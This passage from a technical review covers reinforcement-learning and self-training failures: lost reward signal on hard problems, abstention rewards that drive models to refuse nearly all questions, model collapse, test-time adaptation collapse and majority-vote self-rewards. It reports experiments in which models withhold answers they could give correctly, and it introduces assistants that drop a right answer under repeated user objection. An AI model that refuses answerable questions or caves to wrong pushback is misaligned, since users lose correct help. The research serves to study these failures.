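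Razin and colleagues tested GPT-2 and T5, two early language models, on a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets had many inputs with low rewards and almost no variation in reward, and reinforcement learning did little to raise the rewards on these inputs. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and adding an entropy bonus were not enough to solve this. The Adam optimizer did not solve it either, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and inputs with more varied rewards still dominate that gradient. A short phase of supervised training before reinforcement learning worked much better. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

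GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives a rare success a large effect, but this does not help when a group contains no successes.

### Restoring a signal on unsolved problems

One common response is to discard groups with identical rewards and sample new ones until the batch is full. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes this method, which comes from an algorithm called DAPO. The method makes every update useful, but it doesn't make success on a hard problem more frequent. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only about one in 125 groups of eight attempts has mixed rewards.

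Making the problem easier restores the signal. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the opening of a reference solution to complete, and adjusts the length of the opening to keep the success rate $p$ near a target. Without division by the standard deviation, the signal is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.05 at 5%. Once the model can solve the problem alone often enough, it gets no opening. The method needs a reference solution for every problem. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead puts help from a stronger teacher model in the prompt, and trains the smaller model only on its own responses.

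Denser rewards, such as partial credit, also create differences within a group, but these may not favour right answers. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that GRPO reinforces a wrong answer if it scores above the group's average. If three wrong answers earn −1 and a fourth earns −0.6, the mean is −0.9, so the fourth gets a positive advantage. Partial credit therefore needs to reward real steps towards a solution. Some methods that *EP-GRPO* surveys compute advantages from the entropy of the model's token choices when all the rewards are equal. This produces an update, but entropy does not indicate which answers are right.

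### Rewards for abstaining

On questions a model can answer, the signal can disappear because of a reward that developers use to reduce false statements. Under this rule, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$, and abstaining earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward for giving it is

$$m = q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$$

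A rational agent answers when $m$ is positive, that is, when $q$ is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.82 for a penalty of 4.5.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that a model trained by gradient steps can end up abstaining on everything. Suppose the model first decides whether to answer, and let $a$ be the probability that it does. Softmax computes $a$ from a logit $v$, whose starting value is $v_0$. With a KL anchor of strength $\beta$, the gradient on the logit is

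$$a(1-a)\,\big[\,m - \beta(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward, and the second comes from the KL anchor, which is supposed to pull the model back towards its original behaviour. The factor $a(1-a)$ multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.00001 when it answers once in 100,000 attempts. So when the model has nearly stopped answering, the reward and the anchor can do little to make it start again.

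This factor does harm mainly because a network uses many of the same weights to decide whether to answer each question, so losses on hard questions also lower the probability of answering easy ones. If each question had its own logit, that logit would settle at $v_0 + m/\beta$, and with a weak anchor the model would answer the questions worth answering and abstain on the rest.

Suppose 80% of the questions are hard and the model answers them correctly 25% of the time, while the other 20% are easy and it answers them correctly 95% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 4.5, answering earns −3.1 on average on a hard question and 0.7 on an easy one. A model that answers everything averages −2.4, one that answers nothing gets 0, and one that answers only the easy questions averages 0.145. Answering nothing therefore achieves almost all of the possible improvement. As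 the model cuts its answering rate on all questions to 1%, its average reward rises steadily to −0.02, so an engineer who watches only the reward would see progress.

Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average reward then approaches zero roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time. The anchor cannot rule out this outcome because the KL penalty for total silence is finite. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, the penalty is 2.1 before weighting and at most about 0.1 after applying typical weights of 0.001 to 0.05. The model can eventually recover by learning to separate easy questions from hard ones, but that may take far longer than a normal training run.

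### How sparse answers change the penalty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a separate error. Suppose seven answers in a group of eight abstain and the other is wrong, with a penalty of 4.5. The rewards are −4.5 and seven zeros, with a mean of −0.56 and a standard deviation of 1.49, so the wrong answer's advantage is

$$\frac{-4.5 + 0.56}{1.49} = -2.6$$

With a penalty of 1, the numerator and denominator would both be 4.5 times smaller, so the advantage would still be −2.6. A lone right answer gets +2.6. In general, a lone answer in a group of $G$ gets an advantage of $\pm\sqrt{G-1}$, regardless of the size of its reward. When answers are this rare, the algorithm behaves as if the penalty were 1, and the threshold for answering moves from 0.82 to 0.5.

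Suppose the model gets a question right 70% of the time. Under the intended rule, answering it earns −0.65 on average, so the model should abstain. GRPO pushes the model towards abstaining while it still answers often, but pushes it back towards answering once it answers in fewer than about one in $G$ attempts. The answering rate settles near $1/G$, so it depends mainly on the group size, and the penalty the developer chose has little influence. Che and colleagues checked this by training a small answer-or-abstain component on top of a frozen language model. When answers were rare, the penalty did not affect the direction or speed of learning.

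Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this distortion, but it does not prevent the collapse into silence, because the factor $a(1-a)$ remains.

### The forced-answer test

Che and colleagues tested whether a model that stops answering has forgotten the answers by making their models answer anyway. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions with a penalty of 4.5, using an algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation. Of the training questions, 80% were hard ones that the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and 20% were easy ones that it got right at least 90% of the time. The first token of each response was a choice between answering and refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly.

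In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering 500 easy questions outside the training set fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer and sampled 256 answers per question, 94% to 97% were right throughout training. This is self-doubt in the behavioural sense, because the model withheld answers it could get right.

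A control experiment traced the collapse to the reward signal from the hard questions. When the researchers removed that signal but kept the KL anchor and the same random choices, the median probability of answering easy questions stayed at 1.000. The measured reward gradient was 108 in the control and exactly zero in the collapsed models, where the anchor's gradient was also below $2 \times 10^{-10}$.

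The 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps, but later partly recovered. Its median probability of answering easy questions stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then returned to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The mean was only 0.65 at the end, so the model still refused many questions it could answer. There was only one such run, so it doesn't show how common late recovery is.

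### When abstention rewards work

In Che and colleagues' analysis, the collapse needs three conditions. First, the model must lose reward on average by answering everything, which happens when its average accuracy is below the threshold. Second, its decisions about different questions must depend on shared weights, through an internal signal of limited range. Third, abstaining must be one of the choices the model makes during training. An entropy bonus does not help, because it fades along with the reward gradient. Reversing the order of the two models in the KL divergence would help, because the reversed divergence grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero.

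Several studies have rewarded abstention without causing a total collapse. *TruthRL* (2025) used a penalty of 1. During training, abstention became more common in groups without a right answer and less common in groups with one. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL's training data may have kept accuracy above the threshold of 0.5, for instance because the model could look up documents, but they did not test this. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models.

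In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), abstaining received the same reward as a correct answer. The trained Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions in one factual test and 27.5% in a graduate-level science test, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. It would have earned the full reward by always abstaining, so the reward cannot explain why it kept answering. The paper attributes this to the model reaching a high reward while changing its behaviour as little as possible.

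A model can still collapse with a penalty of 1. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same rewards as *TruthRL* on questions that people had typed into Google. With 64 questions per batch, the model soon abstained on everything and stopped learning. Most of the groups that influenced abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining always has a positive advantage. The table shows results for two models on that dataset, including results with Gao and colleagues' own method.

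| Training | Llama-3.1-8B right | Llama-3.1-8B abstains | Llama-3.1-8B wrong | Qwen2.5-7B right | Qwen2.5-7B abstains | Qwen2.5-7B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Right 1, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Right 1, abstain 0, wrong −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

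Both models started with accuracy below 50%, so answering every question would have lost reward. The less accurate model ended up abstaining far more, which fits Che and colleagues' account.

KARL rewards abstaining if the group of attempts at a question contains no right answer, and penalises it otherwise. In the first stage of training, half the questions use the plain right-or-wrong reward, so that the model improves its answers before it learns when to withhold them. The method leaves more wrong answers than the fixed penalty does, probably because a single right answer is enough for a question to count as answerable. With eight attempts, a question that the model gets right 20% of the time would count as answerable 83% of the time.

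The first stage can also keep the model from being rewarded for abstaining in the second. When Gao and colleagues used the plain reward on every question in the first stage, the model completely stopped abstaining. The second stage rewarded abstention, but the model never abstained, so it never received that reward.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested abstention on grade-school mathematics, with a model that was right about 70% of the time when it answered. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward if the penalty for a wrong answer is about 2.3. With a penalty four times as large, both runs ended with the model abstaining on at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Answering would have been better than abstaining only if accuracy exceeded about 90%, and the model reached 77% to 80% before it almost entirely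 stopped answering.

At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, the model still answered 94% of problems, because its accuracy on the problems it answered rose past the required 75% within 40 steps.

These runs extend the evidence from Che and colleagues, who used short factual questions, one family of models, and training sets designed to meet the conditions for collapse. Che and colleagues' models chose between two special tokens at the start of a response, while Bottman and Oblomkov's could write "I don't know" at the end of a worked solution. But both experiments used Qwen2.5 models, and Che and colleagues' proofs do not cover an ordinary language model in which answers and refusals share all their weights.

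Other methods change the reward for abstaining during training. *TIAR* (2026) adjusts it to the difficulty of each question, and *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) lowers it when the model refuses too often. These adjustments have to act early, because once every response in a group is an abstention, the advantages are zero regardless of the reward for abstaining. Discarding and resampling these groups doesn't help. Che and colleagues prove that it leaves the average effect of the reward per generated response unchanged, so the model stops answering after the same amount of computation.

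### Answer in training, abstain in use

Che and colleagues' repair removes the choice to abstain from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$, and it earns

$$R = \alpha y + 1 - (y - c)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, the system withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold, such as 0.82. The expected gradient on the reported confidence is $2(q-c)$, without a factor like $a(1-a)$ that could shrink it to zero while the report is still wrong.

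The reward for a correct answer, $\alpha$, has to be greater than 1. With the Brier term alone, a calibrated model would average 0.79 on questions it gets right 30% of the time and 0.91 on questions it gets right 10% of the time, so it could increase its reward by answering badly and reporting low confidence. With $\alpha = 2$, the averages are 1.39 and 1.11. The calibration reward in RLCR corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, where the incentive to improve approaches zero as accuracy does.

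With $\alpha = 2$, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The share of easy questions on which its confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. In a single run, the larger model passed the threshold on 98% of easy questions, with an accuracy of 94% and a Brier score of 0.05. A small component computed the confidence from the model's internal activity, so the experiment does not show whether confidence stated in words would work as well.

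The threshold must not be used in training. In a simulation, the researchers gave every confidence below 0.75 the same score, and the learned confidence fell to 0.7499 and stayed there. The repair also doesn't help the model learn to solve problems it never gets right. Its confidence on them can fall to the right level, but its answers all still earn the same correctness reward.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, trained a model only for accuracy, then separately fitted a confidence estimator to its internal activity and withheld the least confident answers. They compared methods at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions answered, because a model can lower its error rate just by answering fewer questions. Averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions, their method's error rate was 1.5 percentage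 points lower than with *TruthRL*, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with two other forms of abstention training. However, it beat *TruthRL* in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

They also found that *TruthRL* had mostly learned to answer better. About 84% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong, and a good confidence estimator on the untrained model did equally well. Retraining *TruthRL* with different rewards for abstaining hardly changed its coverage, while moving a threshold changes coverage immediately.

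A single model can also learn to answer or abstain according to an accuracy target in the prompt, as He, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. Earlier attempts had produced models that behaved the same way whatever the target. The new method preserves the part of the training signal that distinguishes the targets, and changes the reward on a schedule to keep training stable.

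## Models that learn from their own outputs

A model can also train on its own answers, without labels or an outside judge. Each guess becomes a training target, so an early mistake can grow as training repeats it. Developers do this deliberately when they fine-tune a model on text it wrote or update a deployed model on unlabelled inputs. They also do it by accident when they train on text collected from the web, because models wrote some of it.

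The effect depends on how the model chooses its targets. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 70% probability of showing a cat and 30% of showing a dog. If it picks its training label at random with these probabilities, the gradient on the cat logit is −0.3 when it picks "cat" and 0.7 when it picks "dog". The average is

$$0.7 \times (-0.3) + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$$

so training favours neither label on average. If the label is always the likelier class, the gradient is −0.3 every time, and the probability of "cat" climbs towards 1 even if the photograph shows a dog.

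### How rare outcomes disappear

Random labels avoid this push, but they cause a slower problem when each new model learns from the previous one. Suppose one sentence in 100 mentions a rare disease, and each model learns from 100 sentences that its predecessor wrote. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. A model that only copies frequencies then gives the disease a probability of zero, and so does every later model. After ten generations, the chance that the disease is no longer mentioned is about 84%.

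Common topics also drift. Let $D_t$ be the chance that two sentences from generation $t$ are about different topics. If each model learns from $n$ sentences, the average change per generation is

$$D_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) D_t$$

This measure of variety halves in 69 generations with 100 sentences, and in about 690,000 with a million. Larger samples therefore slow the loss, but *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of error besides sampling: limits on what a network can represent and imperfect training.

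In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models collapse when they train on model-written data over several generations. Rare content disappears and the output becomes repetitive. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that the damage depends on discarding the original data, and that developers can prevent the collapse by keeping the real data and adding the synthetic data to it. In the disease example, if each model trains on the 100 original sentences plus 100 new ones, the disease's share can never fall below 0.5%, and a later model can recover from an unlucky sample.

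Work from 2026 mostly supports both findings. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when synthetic samples fully replace real ones, and argues that even 1% real data qualitatively changes the outcome. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes anchoring on human data as the standard remedy. Developers may not notice the damage early, because language models can stay fluent while losing facts. *SynthSentry* (2026) starts from this pattern.

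Another safeguard is to restart from the same base model in every round, so errors in one round's weights do not carry over to the next. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) combines this with training on all the verified data collected so far, but the method needs a strong labeller to check the answers, so it is not a closed loop.

### Five rounds of self-training

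Most research on collapse measures accuracy or how closely the output resembles real data. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) measured confidence. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, answer 3,000 trivia questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers for two epochs without filtering out the wrong ones. They repeated this with each new model for five rounds. They tested each model on the same 600 multiple-choice questions and ran the loop with three random seeds.

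The original model was right 57.3% of the time with an average confidence of 96.3%, which left little room for confidence to rise. The researchers therefore roughly calibrated it with temperature scaling and applied the same scaling to the later models. After five rounds, average confidence was 4.9 percentage points higher than accuracy.

Accuracy barely changed, at 56.7%. Overall, the model also remained about as good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, went from 0.711 to 0.704, which is within the noise. So the confidence scale changed much more than the model's knowledge. But accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, and rescaling the confidence generally cannot fix that.

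Accuracy did not fall in any run, but this does not contradict the earlier findings of collapse, because five rounds of trivia followed by a multiple-choice test would probably not reveal the loss of rare facts.

Sumit and colleagues traced the rising confidence to two common design choices. One was top-p sampling, which here kept only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reached 95%. If one token has a probability of 96%, it is the only candidate, so the model always picks it and the average gradient is no longer zero. Only one candidate was left at 73% of steps at the start and at 90% after five rounds.

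The second epoch also lowered entropy, because it trained the model on the same answers again. Suppose two answers are equally likely, and one update moves the probabilities to 60–40 in favour of whichever one the model wrote. Entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673. If a second update on the same answer moves the probabilities to 70–30, entropy falls to 0.611, and the total drop is about four times the drop from the first update alone.

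In the standard loop, the entropy of the generated answers fell by 60% over four rounds. The model kept 79.5% of its entropy per round, compared with 85.6% without top-p and 94.4% with a single epoch. Training for two epochs on half the answers, which takes the same number of updates as one epoch on all of them, kept 88.1%, so less training does not fully explain the benefit of a single epoch. Entropy stayed flat when the researchers both removed top-p and used a single epoch, but they tried this combination with only one seed.

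The table shows how other changes to the loop affected the model after five rounds. The last column gives average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, with the original scaling.

| Change to the loop | Accuracy | AUROC | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 0.704 | +4.9 |
| One epoch per round | 56.9% | 0.727 | −1.7 |
| Entropy bonus | 56.5% | 0.715 | 0.0 |
| Focal loss | 56.5% | 0.742 | −13.2 |
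| Half the answers replaced with reference answers | 56.9% | 0.720 | −19.0 |

The focal loss, which like Ruan and colleagues' weighted loss gives less weight to confident tokens, improved the ranking of answers but made the model severely underconfident. Mixing in real data, the standard defence against collapse, made the model even more underconfident. Most of this underconfidence was a change of scale, which the researchers could correct without labels by rescaling each model's logits until its average entropy matched that of the calibrated original. For the model trained on mixed data, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.192 to 0.074.

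When the model's answers were filtered so that it trained only on the half it was most confident about, it ended up 4.6 points overconfident, compared with 0.3 points underconfident when it trained on a random half. The filtered result comes from one seed, but the direction makes sense, since the filter selects the answers with the lowest entropy. Outside checks have limits too. Sumit and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the early gains from an external verifier levelled off or reversed unless the verifier was perfectly reliable.

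### Why minimising entropy can lead to one class for everything

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives, for example when a hospital uses a classifier with a new scanner. The best-known method, Tent (2021), adjusts the scales and shifts in the model's normalisation layers to lower the entropy of its predictions. The reasoning is that confident predictions are usually more accurate.

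With two classes, let $z$ be the gap between their logits and $p$ the probability of the first class. The gradient of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -p(1-p)\,z$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it widens every gap between class probabilities, whichever class is right. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Han, Na and Hwang, 2025) points out that the gradient disappears when the probabilities are equal and when the model is certain. Equal probabilities are unstable because any small gap will grow. Certainty gives an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, even if the model puts every image in the same class. Putting every image in one class with certainty is called the trivial solution, and a model that reaches it has collapsed, meaning that its output no longer depends on the input.

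Streams dominated by one class push a model towards this solution. Suppose a wildlife camera sends ten photographs. Eight lean towards "deer" with a gap of 1, and two lean towards "fox" with a gap of −1. An adjustable shift adds the same amount to all ten gaps. Each photograph pushes the shift towards the class it favours with a force of 0.2, so the total push is 1.2 towards "deer". Once the shift exceeds 1, the model labels the foxes as deer too, and all ten photographs push the same way. With five photographs of each kind, the forces would cancel.

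A single kind of corruption can create the same imbalance even when the true classes are balanced. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier with 1,000 classes on photographs with heavy artificial fog. Before entropy minimisation, the classifier labelled 25.5% of them "geyser", although only 0.2% showed geysers. Afterwards, it labelled 99.3% of them "geyser".

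The same pattern appeared with tissue images from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. About half the images at each hospital showed tumours. At one hospital, the classifier initially labelled 85.0% of images normal, and adaptation by entropy minimisation raised this to 100%. At another, adaptation lowered the share labelled normal from 62.8% to 52.4%, close to the correct proportion. The size of the initial skew therefore seems to influence whether entropy minimisation helps or harms.

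Batch normalisation makes correlated streams more harmful, because during adaptation it rescales each image using the average and spread of the current batch. These statistics are misleading if the batch contains only deer, or mixes images corrupted by snow and blur. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested classifiers on corrupted photographs sorted by class. Adapting with Tent reduced the accuracy of a network with batch normalisation from 18.0% to 2.1%, but raised that of a vision transformer, which normalises each image separately, from 29.9% to 47.3%. On a long stream that mixed 15 kinds of corruption, however, Tent lowered the transformer's accuracy to 16.5%, so changing the normalisation is not enough to make adaptation reliable.

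### Early evidence on how the collapse unfolds

Niu and colleagues also tracked the size of the gradient during adaptation. In a run that collapsed, it suddenly jumped and then fell to almost zero. With milder corruption, it stayed in a stable range and the model worked well. The fall fits the formula above, where the factor $p(1-p)$ approaches zero as predictions become certain, leaving a collapsed model almost no gradient with which to recover.

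The researchers tried clipping the gradient to limit the jump, but a small limit kept the model from learning much and a larger one did not prevent the collapse. They instead built a method called SAR, which skips images whose entropy is above 2.76 (the maximum with 1,000 classes is 6.91) and favours weights for which a small change would not alter the entropy much. If the average entropy becomes unusually low, SAR resets the adjusted weights.

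In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) reproduced a different kind of collapse with only two input dimensions. Their classifier separated two clusters of points centred at −1 and 1 along one axis. They then rotated the points slightly and added noise, mostly at right angles to that axis. Entropy minimisation raised accuracy and kept it high when the noise variance was 4, but when the variance was 25, accuracy rose and then fell because the classifier began to use the noise.

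Relying on the noise can lower the classifier's entropy more because the noise has larger values. Suppose a point has a useful coordinate of 1 and a noise coordinate of 5. Relying on the useful coordinate gives a logit gap of 1 and an entropy of 0.58, while relying on the noise gives a gap of 5 and an entropy of 0.04. The prediction based on noise is much more confident but contains no information about the class. Collapse here means a lasting fall in accuracy, since the classifier can still use both labels.

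Because accuracy rises before it falls, a short test can make a method look safe. Press and colleagues built streams of 7.5 million photographs, ten times as long as the usual benchmark, with corruptions that change gradually. One method, ETA, had an accuracy of 43.8% on the usual benchmark, compared with 18.0% without adaptation. On the long stream of medium difficulty, it ended at 1.1%, compared with 17.3% without adaptation. Of the seven existing methods that updated weights, only EATA, which penalizes changes to important weights, remained more accurate than the unadapted network at all three levels of difficulty. With a vision transformer, EATA also became less accurate than the unadapted network.

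### Filters and reweighting

Many methods skip images that look unreliable. This filtering can remove some harmful updates, but a model can still reach the lowest possible entropy on the remaining images by assigning them all to one class. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested this weakness by adapting classifiers only on images they initially got wrong, then measuring accuracy on all images. It also tested long mixtures of corruptions, streams sorted by class and streams of one image at a time. The table gives average accuracy over five vision models. DeYO is a filter that also checks whether a prediction changes when the shapes in the image are destroyed.

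| Method | Mixed corruptions | Class order | One image at a time | Initially misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.9% | 29.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 30.9% | 33.2% | 21.7% |
| SAR | 39.5% | 38.8% | 37.2% | 33.8% |
| DeYO | 38.1% | 43.1% | 44.0% | 29.8% |
| ZeroSiam | 44.2% | 52.9% | 52.5% | 52.0% |

On the misclassified images, DeYO did little better than no adaptation on average, and it made accuracy worse in 12 of 20 conditions.

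Nielen and colleagues keep every image but change its weight. They divide each image's entropy loss by the number of classes times the share of recent images with the same predicted class. In the wildlife example, each "deer" photograph gets a weight of 0.625 and each "fox" photograph a weight of 2.5, so the two groups have equal total weight. On the tissue images, this raised average accuracy from 87.4% to 96.5% with one type of network, while Tent reached 87.9% and collapsed on many pairs of hospitals.

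The method depends on a good estimate of how often the model predicts each class, which is hard to get from class-ordered streams or tiny batches. On a class-ordered stream, it raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 39.8% to 56.2%, but DeYO reached 62.4%. Equal weights, like other kinds of rebalancing, can cause errors when one class really is rare.

### Asymmetric branches and ranking constraints

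ZeroSiam changes the network instead of selecting images. It computes an image's internal features once and sends them to the classifier along two branches. One branch passes through a small extra layer, and the other goes straight to the classifier. If $p^o$ and $p^r$ are the probabilities from these two branches, the loss is

$$L = H(p^o) + D(p^o, p^r)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between them. The gradient flows only through $p^o$, which is the asymmetry. The extra layer starts by passing the features on unchanged. If it learns a shortcut, such as favouring one class, $p^o$ moves away from $p^r$ and the second term grows. Even a fixed random layer raised the accuracy of a vision transformer from 47.3% to 60.7% on a class-ordered stream, and a trained layer raised it to 64.1%.

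Both terms of the loss are zero if both branches put every image in the same class with certainty, so the loss alone does not rule out this trivial solution. Chen and colleagues argue that the design does rule it out, but the protection must then come from the path that training takes, and their proof of stability rests on assumptions about that path. The experiments do support their claim. After adapting to images of pure noise, the network still reached about 72% accuracy on foggy photographs, while another method's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 27.2%.

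The gains were less clear for language models. ZeroSiam raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B on four mathematics tests from 24.6% to 28.6%, but most of this increase came from solving three more problems on a 30-problem test.

Han and colleagues use the fact that a partly hidden object should be harder to recognise. Their method hides more and more of the object in an image and trains the predictions for the more hidden versions to match those for the clearer ones. It also penalises the model unless entropy rises with the amount hidden. If $S_i$ is the entropy for a clearer version, $S_j$ the entropy for a more hidden one and $m$ a margin, the penalty is

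$$\max(0,\; S_i - S_j + m)$$

A model that gives every version the same answer with certainty receives a penalty of $m$. However, the gradient of this penalty only lowers $S_i$ and never raises $S_j$, so it cannot help a collapsed model recover.

On a sequence of 15 corruptions, the ranking method had an average error rate of 39.2%, compared with 55.8% without adaptation and 51.0% for Tent. Training on the model's own top labels worked for the first nine corruptions, but the error rate jumped to 93.8% on the tenth and stayed above 98% afterwards. The ranking method's stability on this sequence is encouraging, but ETA looked stable on a similar one before failing on longer streams. The method also relies on a vision transformer's attention scores to find the object.

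### Resets

The simplest remedy is to restore the original weights regularly, much like the resets for networks that have lost plasticity. RDumb runs ETA and resets it every 1,000 updates. On the long stream of medium difficulty, resetting raised accuracy from 1.1% to 38.9%. Each reset sacrifices little accuracy because ETA reaches its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 updates. The exact interval makes little difference as long as it isn't too short. In tuning experiments, accuracy was 46.7% with resets every 1,000 updates, 46.4% with 2,000 and 42.1% with 125.

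Resets limit how long damage can last, but a model can still learn the wrong thing between resets. On the hardest streams, one of the nine networks that Press and colleagues tested was less accurate with RDumb (8.0%) than without adaptation (9.3%). Resets also discard anything useful the model has learned.

Resetting only when something goes wrong would avoid this waste, but it requires a reliable alarm. Large weights are a poor one, since in the *RDumb* experiments the weights grew noticeably only after accuracy had collapsed. SAR's entropy alarm raised a vision transformer's accuracy on snowy photographs from 19.7% to 49.1%. But with another network and a different distortion, accuracy was 9.2% with or without the alarm, half its level without adaptation. Predictions can evidently become much worse before their average entropy is low enough to trigger a reset.

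### Majority votes as rewards

Language models can reward themselves in a similar way. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers a question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and reinforces the responses that agree with it. If that answer is wrong, the model is rewarded for it at every step, as if a verifier kept wrongly accepting it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how each update makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer, which increases that answer's share of the next vote. The most common answer is wrong much more often on harder questions.

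More votes help only if the model already favours the right answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two errors, an unlucky sample of votes and a wrong underlying majority. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority is right in 68% of votes with five responses and about 95% with 65. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, these figures become 32% and 5%. Extra responses then make the wrong label more certain. In general, if $\rho$ is the chance of a right answer and $m$ the number of responses, the chance that the vote misses the underlying majority is at most

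$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

The model's responses alone generally cannot show whether that majority is right. Wang and colleagues propose a method that updates the model more cautiously when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. However, it is designed to reduce the effects of unlucky samples, so a confident wrong majority can still mislead the model.

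A model's average score can rise even as it gets worse at some problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked three models' accuracy on individual problems during training. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, while the models learned to solve only 0.7% that they could not solve before. Most of the improvement in average scores came from problems the models could already sometimes solve.

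The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, improved from 43.9% to 52.1% on MATH-500, even though 53.8% of the problems ended up in the "degraded" group. Only 46.2% of the problems were outside that group, so unless the final score comes from an earlier checkpoint, the model must still have solved some degraded problems part of the time, and the label covers partial losses as well as complete ones. Qwen3-4B had only 0.8% of problems in the degraded group on the same test.

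The right answer often won the majority vote early in training, even on problems where the model ended up with a wrong one. For Llama on MATH-500, the right answer won on about 58% of these problems at first and almost never in the final third of training. Lin and colleagues use the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, as a warning sign. It rises while answers compete for the majority and falls once the model settles, before average accuracy visibly drops.

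Their remedy reduces the reward while the majority answer is unstable, gives a small reward to common minority answers, and skips many updates on problems that were once contested but now have a dominant answer. It raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama and from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama, it also reduced the share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0%. But the flip rate also falls when a model settles on the right answer, and it can't be used to detect a wrong answer that dominates from the start.

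*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that methods that reward a model for its own confidence, or for agreement among its answers, all amplify the model's existing preferences and eventually collapse, whatever the training settings. They can still bring quick gains when confidence matches correctness, so the paper concludes that they are useful for test-time training but not for unlimited improvement.

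Outside information can stop a model from reinforcing its own errors. When a tool can check the answers, tool verification does so before the votes are counted. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) instead obtained true labels for some of the questions that the model had labelled wrongly, which substantially reduced collapse. The most effective rule for choosing these questions relied on already knowing the correct answers, so it represents an ideal case. Even with this rule, one of the models still tended to collapse when trained without a KL anchor.

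## Self-doubt under repeated rejection and repeated checking

Repeated answers change a model's weights in self-training, but a user who types "try again" seven times changes only the context. The model's response to that repetition therefore comes from a tendency it had already learned in training.

Suppose a pupil keeps telling the homework assistant that its correct answer to 17 × 6 is wrong. The assistant may give in and change its answer from 102 to 112. It may also criticise itself, apologising at length and calling itself useless, whether or not it changes the number. Excessive rechecking can happen without any objection from the pupil, as when the assistant works out 17 × 6 four times before it replies. In each case the right answer appears at some point, whereas a model that has learned blanket abstention never gives it.

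### Giving up a right answer

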